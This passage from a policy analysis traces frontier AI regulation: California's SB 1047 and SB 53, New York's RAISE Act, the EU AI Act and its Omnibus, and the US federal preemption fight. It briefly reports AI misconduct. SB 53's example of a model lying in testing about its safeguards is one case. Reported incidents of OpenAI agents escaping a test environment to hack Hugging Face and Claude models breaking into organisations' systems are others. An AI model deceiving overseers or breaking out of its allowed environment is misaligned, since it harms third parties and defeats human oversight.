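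Wiener accepted many of these requests in August. He removed the division and the perjury penalty, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. The quality of a company's protocol would affect its liability, as Anthropic had wanted. But the attorney general could still ask a court to act before any harm occurred, and the cloud checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower protection remained. The amendments made one requirement stricter by moving the start of annual audits from 2028 to 2026, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show.

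Amodei told Newsom on 21 August that the new bill was halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. He wrote in Anthropic (2024)'s second letter that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". He also blamed the bill's supporters for taking too long to deal with burdens that did little to prevent catastrophe. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill. He told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed to appease "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for academics and open-source developers.

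### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to rules that depended on a model's size and cost. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, so the bill could give the public false confidence. He also complained that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

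In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener protested that Governor Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. The two objections are compatible, since a size threshold can miss dangerous small models and burden harmless uses of large ones. But the threshold alone cannot explain the veto, because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Newsom may have minded the threshold less in SB 53 because that law mainly requires disclosure, which burdens a company little even if the law covers it unnecessarily.

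Newsom rejected two of the opponents' broader claims, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating national security risks. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he first wanted better evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He opened his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which shows that he had the industry's importance in mind but does not prove that lobbying decided the matter.

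### SB 53 and the turn to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. One of its three leaders was Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's final report in June 2025 recommended a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing any particular bill, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations.

SB 53 places most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model or a major cyberattack that a model made possible. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

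Reportable incidents include some kinds of deception by an AI system. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, another release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards against bioweapons work. The developer must report the lie if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

The release also stresses that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. The law omits the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement, the checks on cloud customers and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law counts as large.

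Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the supporters of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in September 2025. The company contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a late campaign against the bill, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

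Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored both of Wiener's bills. Their persistence fits Sabatier's expectation that a coalition with shared beliefs will survive a defeat, although his theory concerns decades and this case covers only two years.

OpenAI asked Newsom's office to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. This would have spared companies from proving much the same thing to several governments. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought it could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards".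 The final law lets companies meet its incident-reporting duty by following designated federal rules, a much narrower provision than the one OpenAI wanted.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and expert judgment to conclude that the model lacked it. Calvin did not find the wording ambiguous. Because SB 53 lets companies write the safety commitments that the state enforces, they can make those commitments harder to violate by wording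 them vaguely.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while legislators were debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode, which had three full-time employees, received one too. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI demanded all of Calvin's private communications about the bill. Calvin accused the company of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

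Kwon answered that Encode had supported Musk's side in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone with a competing commercial interest, and that subpoenas are an ordinary way to gather information in litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so OpenAI had a reason to ask about a connection. Encode denied receiving money from Musk and refused to hand over documents. Calvin said OpenAI did not respond to the refusal.

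OpenAI's explanation accounts for its questions about funding better than it accounts for the breadth of its demands. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, also received a subpoena, which he said amounted to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if the company had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

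Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer, writing that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Calvin had waited until Newsom signed the bill to speak out, because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to overshadow the bill. The subpoenas may therefore have affected what campaigners said during the debate, but nothing in the public record links them to a change in the bill's text.

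### New York's RAISE Act and the bills of 2026

Lima-Strong (2025) observed in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that SB 53 could become a template for other states unless Congress overrides such laws. New York used it as one within months. Its legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. That version kept SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

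Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it later, a common arrangement in New York. The amendments followed SB 53 closely. They removed the ban on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and defined large developers by revenue instead of spending on computing power. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

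Illinois legislators took up frontier AI in 2026 with SB 315. In California, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two bills on who should check developers' claims. As first written in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, as first written, would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. A developer could support either idea without accepting the compulsory audits in SB 1047.

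### What the disagreements changed in the laws

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
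| New liability for harm | Yes, tied to the safety plan | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None of its own |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 contains much of what Anthropic requested in July 2024. Companies design their own safety plans, the state enforces honesty about them, no new agency sets technical standards, and the reporting deadline is 15 days. Anthropic's support also made it harder for opponents to argue that no frontier developer could accept the law. But the working group also recommended transparency, and Newsom needed a bill he could sign after his veto. The text would probably look much the same if he had listened mainly to Li and her colleagues, so its resemblance to Anthropic's letter doesn't show how much influence the company had.

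SB 53, California's final law, lacks the shared liability after a catastrophe that Anthropic had called the core of its own proposal. In August 2024 Amodei warned Newsom that, with transparency alone, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53 a year later. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, did not get the exclusively federal system that OpenAI preferred, but neither California nor New York made developers liable for a catastrophe in the way Anthropic had once offered to accept.

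## The European Union: the AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union (EU) has no two-party system, and no party group holds a majority in the European Parliament. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. They pass when the Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, agree on a text. Most of the same developers objected to binding rules in both the United States and the EU, which suggests that the American blocs do not depend on the two-party system. In Europe, the developers found allies in national governments of the left, centre and right.

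The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment and policing. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme because one model can serve thousands of uses. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) recounts that the release caught European policymakers off guard. Legislators then had to decide whether to regulate models as well.

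### Three governments against binding rules for models

In autumn 2023 the negotiators were close to agreeing on a tiered system, with stricter duties for more powerful models, but France, Germany and Italy rejected it in November. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, blamed pressure from the three countries' AI companies and warned that the reversal could stop the whole Act from passing. The most prominent were Mistral, a Paris start-up that publishes open models, and Aleph Alpha, a German developer.

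France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper. Developers would publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. The law itself would focus on how people used the models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. Despite the name, the rules would bind only companies that signed up to them, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

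The best argument for this plan is that harm depends on how a model is used. The plan would also have spared young European companies the compliance costs that Andreessen Horowitz warns of for American start-ups. But a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model cannot retrain the model or inspect how the developer made it, so exempting the developer moves the burden to companies that are often smaller than the developer.

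A shared interest in domestic industry explains the alliance between Germany, France and Italy better than party ideology does. A Social Democrat led the German government, a centrist was president of France, and Giorgia Meloni's nationalist right governed Italy. Local economic interest similarly led Silicon Valley Democrats to oppose California's SB 1047.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and the Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find,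 report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and hacking.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California bills. Chun and colleagues report that this figure was a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, with the Parliament and the Commission on opposite sides.

France, Germany and Italy lost on their main demand, because the duties are binding and the Commission can fine companies that break them. They did better on the details. Providers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk, and Chun and colleagues say President Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied for such exemptions for Mistral. The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's power to fine, which resembles the three governments' request for no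 initial sanctions. This delay is weaker evidence of their influence than the exemptions, since legislators often give companies time to adapt.

### The code of practice and its signatories

The Act sets requirements for model providers but leaves open much of how to meet them. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice to fill this gap, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out how to comply with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories must write a safety framework, assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and send the AI Office a report on each such model.

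A company that signs the code can prove it obeys the Act by following the code, while one that refuses must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the Commission's guidance. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

| Developer | California's SB 1047 (2024) | EU code (2025) |
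|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hesitant support after amendments | Signed |
| OpenAI | Against | Signed |
| Google | Against | Signed, with reservations |
| Meta | Against | Refused |
| xAI | Musk in favour | Signed the safety chapter only |

Anthropic said in July 2025 that the code promoted transparency, safety and accountability. OpenAI presented its signature alongside plans to expand in Europe. The company wanted California to accept the code as proof of compliance with SB 53. Google signed while warning of unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

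Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It agreed that part of the code promoted safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, The Decoder reported. Signing only that chapter fits Musk's support for SB 1047, and it also suited a company that did not want to answer to copyright holders on the code's terms.

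The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Microsoft, Amazon, and the two European start-ups at the centre of the 2023 dispute, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Signing is poor evidence of what a company would have preferred, because the law already bound every signatory and the code was the easiest way to comply. Anthropic's support for SB 53 before it passed was a stronger commitment, because the company could have helped to defeat the bill.

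### The campaign for delay

A week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models by two years. They complained that European regulation had become unclear and overlapping. The Commission refused the next day. Mistral signed the code soon afterwards, though it still hoped to postpone the rules.

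Most of the companies in this campaign buy AI or put it into products. No closely comparable group took part in the fight over SB 1047. A carmaker has good reason to worry about the high-risk rules, which apply to AI it uses in its factories and personnel department as well as the software it sells.

The American government also objected. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry, and in August the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, according to Bertuzzi. The administration and Mistral both wanted lighter rules for models, but Mistral's backers hoped to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies. Yandle's theory of regulatory alliances allows for allies with such different motives.

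On 19 November 2025 the European Commission reversed its position on the high-risk rules and proposed delaying them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The Commission said that national authorities were late in appointing the bodies that check compliance, and that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of that support.

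### What the Omnibus changed

The Parliament preferred fixed dates. It adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A deal expected in April was delayed because negotiators disagreed about products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached agreement on 7 May, and the Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

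| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on synthetic content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
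| Bans on sexual imagery made without consent and on child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will have lasting effects. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that a high-risk system already in use when the rules begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change.

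The Omnibus also relaxed a duty to train staff. Employers must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee a sufficient level of it. It also removed machinery from the full high-risk system. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law, and those requirements should apply by August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online legal commentary.

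The European companies got much of the delay they had asked for on high-risk AI, 16 months for most uses and 12 for products. Their campaign probably helped, since the Commission had flatly refused a pause four months before proposing one. But the standards were also late, and the Commission would have faced that problem even without the companies' letter. The machinery exemption also suits manufacturers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies such changes by the need to avoid overlapping rules, which had been one of the companies' complaints, so here too it is hard to tell how much was due to lobbying and how much to administrative convenience.

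The model developers gained much less, because the Omnibus did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers. The companies' letter had asked for that delay, and the American government disliked those rules most. If American pressure influenced the Omnibus, it did so on high-risk systems, but European industry wanted the same thing there, so nobody can tell the two influences apart.

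Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the new bans came from the Parliament and were not in the Commission's proposal. No industry bloc asked for them. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects the ban on "nudification" to a scandal over xAI's Grok. Providers may not sell systems intended to produce such material. The ban also covers general systems built for other purposes if they foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards.

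The changes did not satisfy critics of the Act. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, because they gave more time to comply without reducing most of the demands.

The Parliament's votes were less divided than the American contest over AI law. In March 89% of those voting supported the changes, far more than any one party group could supply. The share fell to 65% in June, mainly because more members abstained. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, by Lee-Makiyama and Lozano of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, gives an institutional reason for the wider agreement on having a law at all. It argues that without a common law the member states might have split the European market with their own rules. American companies make the same argument for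 federal preemption, but in Europe it supported a binding law, while in Washington it has mostly helped people who want light rules. The paper also claims that the EU wanted to slow AI down so that European companies could catch up. That claim fits poorly with the attempt by the EU's three largest countries in 2023 to free model developers from binding rules.

### The Commission's first use of its powers

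Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

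One set of questions concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, which weakens the American complaint that Brussels singles out American firms. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a violation.

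In October the Commission sought to find out whether security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then admitted that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reported that a testing partner had mistakenly given Claude real internet access.

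Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that companies' warnings about human extinction might be partly marketing. She added that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Her remark is most awkward for Anthropic, which has used such warnings to argue for regulation while selling its models.

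Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research before a product reaches the market, and some argue that this excludes models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission can also cite the duty of providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. If a court accepted the narrower reading, the Act would not cover some of the most serious accidents, since developers test their most capable models before selling them.

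Both companies replied on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the replies, and it had fined neither company. Both companies faced this scrutiny despite having signed the code, and Anthropic was treated no more gently than OpenAI despite having supported regulation in California. Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings could increase tensions with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

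## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

American technology companies have asked Congress for a single set of AI rules for the whole country, as the EU has under its AI Act. In 2025 their allies tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill and a defence bill, and President Trump then tried to weaken those laws by executive order. In 2026 a Republican and a Democrat proposed replacing some state laws with federal duties for developers. By December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals.

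### From the budget bill to the White House framework

In 2025 supporters of preemption put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The margin overstates how much the senators agreed, because Ted Cruz of Texas and other Republicans backed preemption again within months.

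Supporters of preemption next turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to add preemption to it, and Trump endorsed the idea. In December 2025 Scalise gave up, conceding that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames the failure on tactics. It argues that Scalise and Cruz twice tried to remove state laws without offering a meaningful federal standard, and each time united opponents who might otherwise have bargained separately.

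Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. An executive order only instructs federal officials, so this one directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" could also lose some money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

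No court has yet fully tested that claim. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Colorado rewrote the law before a judge ruled. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have pushed Colorado towards a weaker law, but they gave the administration no precedent against other states. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt conflicting laws like Colorado's. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law either.

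The White House had meanwhile returned to Congress with a four-page framework, dated 20 March 2026, that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to the blogger Tree of Woe, in *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II*, the first of its seven parts concerned children and called for age checks and parental controls. This was a sensible place to start because child-safety groups had helped defeat the moratorium. EPIC still called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

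### One national rule or fifty state laws

The best argument for a national rule is that developers usually sell the same model everywhere. If California demands a change, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they cannot vote for California's legislators. States can also impose duties that are hard to meet together. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they may collect or keep. He argues that such conflicts hurt small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state.

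The number of state AI laws is growing. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In May, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, adds the tech right's argument about China.

CCIA also estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

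Defenders of state authority cite Congress's record. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group ARI, points out that states have held technology companies to account for two decades while Congress stalled. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, argues that states can also try different rules and show Congress which ones work, and that a long freeze on state laws would stop them from responding to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

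Preemption could also leave a gap if the federal rules were weak or an unfriendly administration declined to enforce them. Butler responds to the industry that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them. Companies would then have a common standard, and courts could resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal law in the ordinary way.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is fairly weak for laws on catastrophic risk, since New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow California's SB 53. It is stronger for laws on hiring, chatbots and personal data, which differ more and affect many more companies. But states also have the most experience with those subjects, and their residents have the most immediate complaints about them. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes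 and fraud to the states.

### Why Republicans divided

Preemption forces Republicans to choose between light regulation and state power, two things the party has usually favoured together. The tech right puts light regulation first. Populists, who distrust large technology companies, see less reason to give up state power for those companies' convenience. Some conservatives outside the populist wing also object. Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

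Republican states' laws are at risk too. Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a Utah state office. It would also have required a child protection plan from companies whose chatbots minors were likely to use. A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". HB 286 died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

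Four months later Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Voters may have chosen him for reasons other than AI, but other Republican legislators will have noticed that he defied Trump's White House on the issue and still won their party's nomination.

Republicans in Congress have looked for a compromise. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a draft that would override state laws only where they conflicted with federal ones. She combined this preemption with rules to protect children online and to stop AI companies from copying people's voices and faces without permission, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The draft would also require providers of high-risk systems to undergo audits for political discrimination, a concern of conservatives who think AI systems are biased against them.

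### The coalition against preemption

Transformer describes the opponents of the 2025 proposals as child-safety groups, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon, AI-safety campaigners, and left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders. Unions joined them. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejected "any attempt to tie the hands of states" that protect workers.

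The alliance even included two camps of researchers and campaigners who had criticised each other for years. People in AI ethics study harms that automated systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring and lending, while those in AI safety worry more about future systems that could help someone build a weapon or escape human control. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause work on their most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power.

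The ethics camp worries that talk of superintelligence oversells companies' products and distracts regulators from the people those products hurt. The safety camp answers that society must prepare for a catastrophe before it happens, and that a law against biased hiring software would not stop a pathogen. Legislators have limited time, so each camp has some reason to see the other as a competitor.

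The moratorium threatened rules against discrimination as well as rules on catastrophic risk, so each camp could protect its own laws by defending the states' right to legislate. They did not have to agree on which danger was worse or write a bill together. Bannon and Sanders could cooperate for the same reason. They also only had to block the moratorium, which takes far less agreement than passing a law.

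This is hardly an advocacy coalition by Sabatier's standard, because its members share few beliefs about what AI policy should be. It ought to split if Congress offers to spare some members' laws and preempt the others'. A bill introduced in July 2026 would do almost exactly that.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a broader proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they published on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

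Carson called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standards set by state laws into a federal maximum. Roll Call (2026) reported that ARI had already started an advertising campaign against the preemption in Trahan's home state. On 16 June, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

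Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

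The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53, but it is considerably stricter.

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending within three years |
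| Compulsory outside audit | No | Yearly |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | No | Yes, for the commerce secretary |
| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Enforcement | California's attorney general | The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending within three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test would allow more risk when the expected benefits are greater, so a model with enormous expected benefits could pass while still carrying a considerable risk of catastrophe.

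The commerce secretary would gain the power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully ignored one could go to prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds, which would protect developers from improvised orders.

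In return, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" might appear to spare existing laws. The ban has no expiry date, unlike the three-year freeze in the June draft. Section 9 also defines a developer without any size threshold, so a state apparently could not demand incident reports even from a company whose models are too small for the federal law.

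Under the bill, states could still protect children, regulate the companies and people who use AI, enforce general laws on privacy and civil rights, and set rules for their own purchases. Child-safety and civil-rights groups would keep most of what they had fought for. AI-safety groups would lose the state laws they had worked hardest to pass but gain federal audits and a power to stop dangerous models. The bill poses a dilemma for them because the federal rules would be stronger at first, but a later Congress or administration could weaken them, and states could no longer compensate with their own laws.

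The technology industry also had reason to hesitate. The bill would leave most state AI laws in place, because most of them concern uses of AI rather than catastrophic risk. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

Trahan changed this offer after the elections, so it is unknown whether it would have split the opposition. On 19 November she published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override state laws only if they protect people less than the federal law does. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

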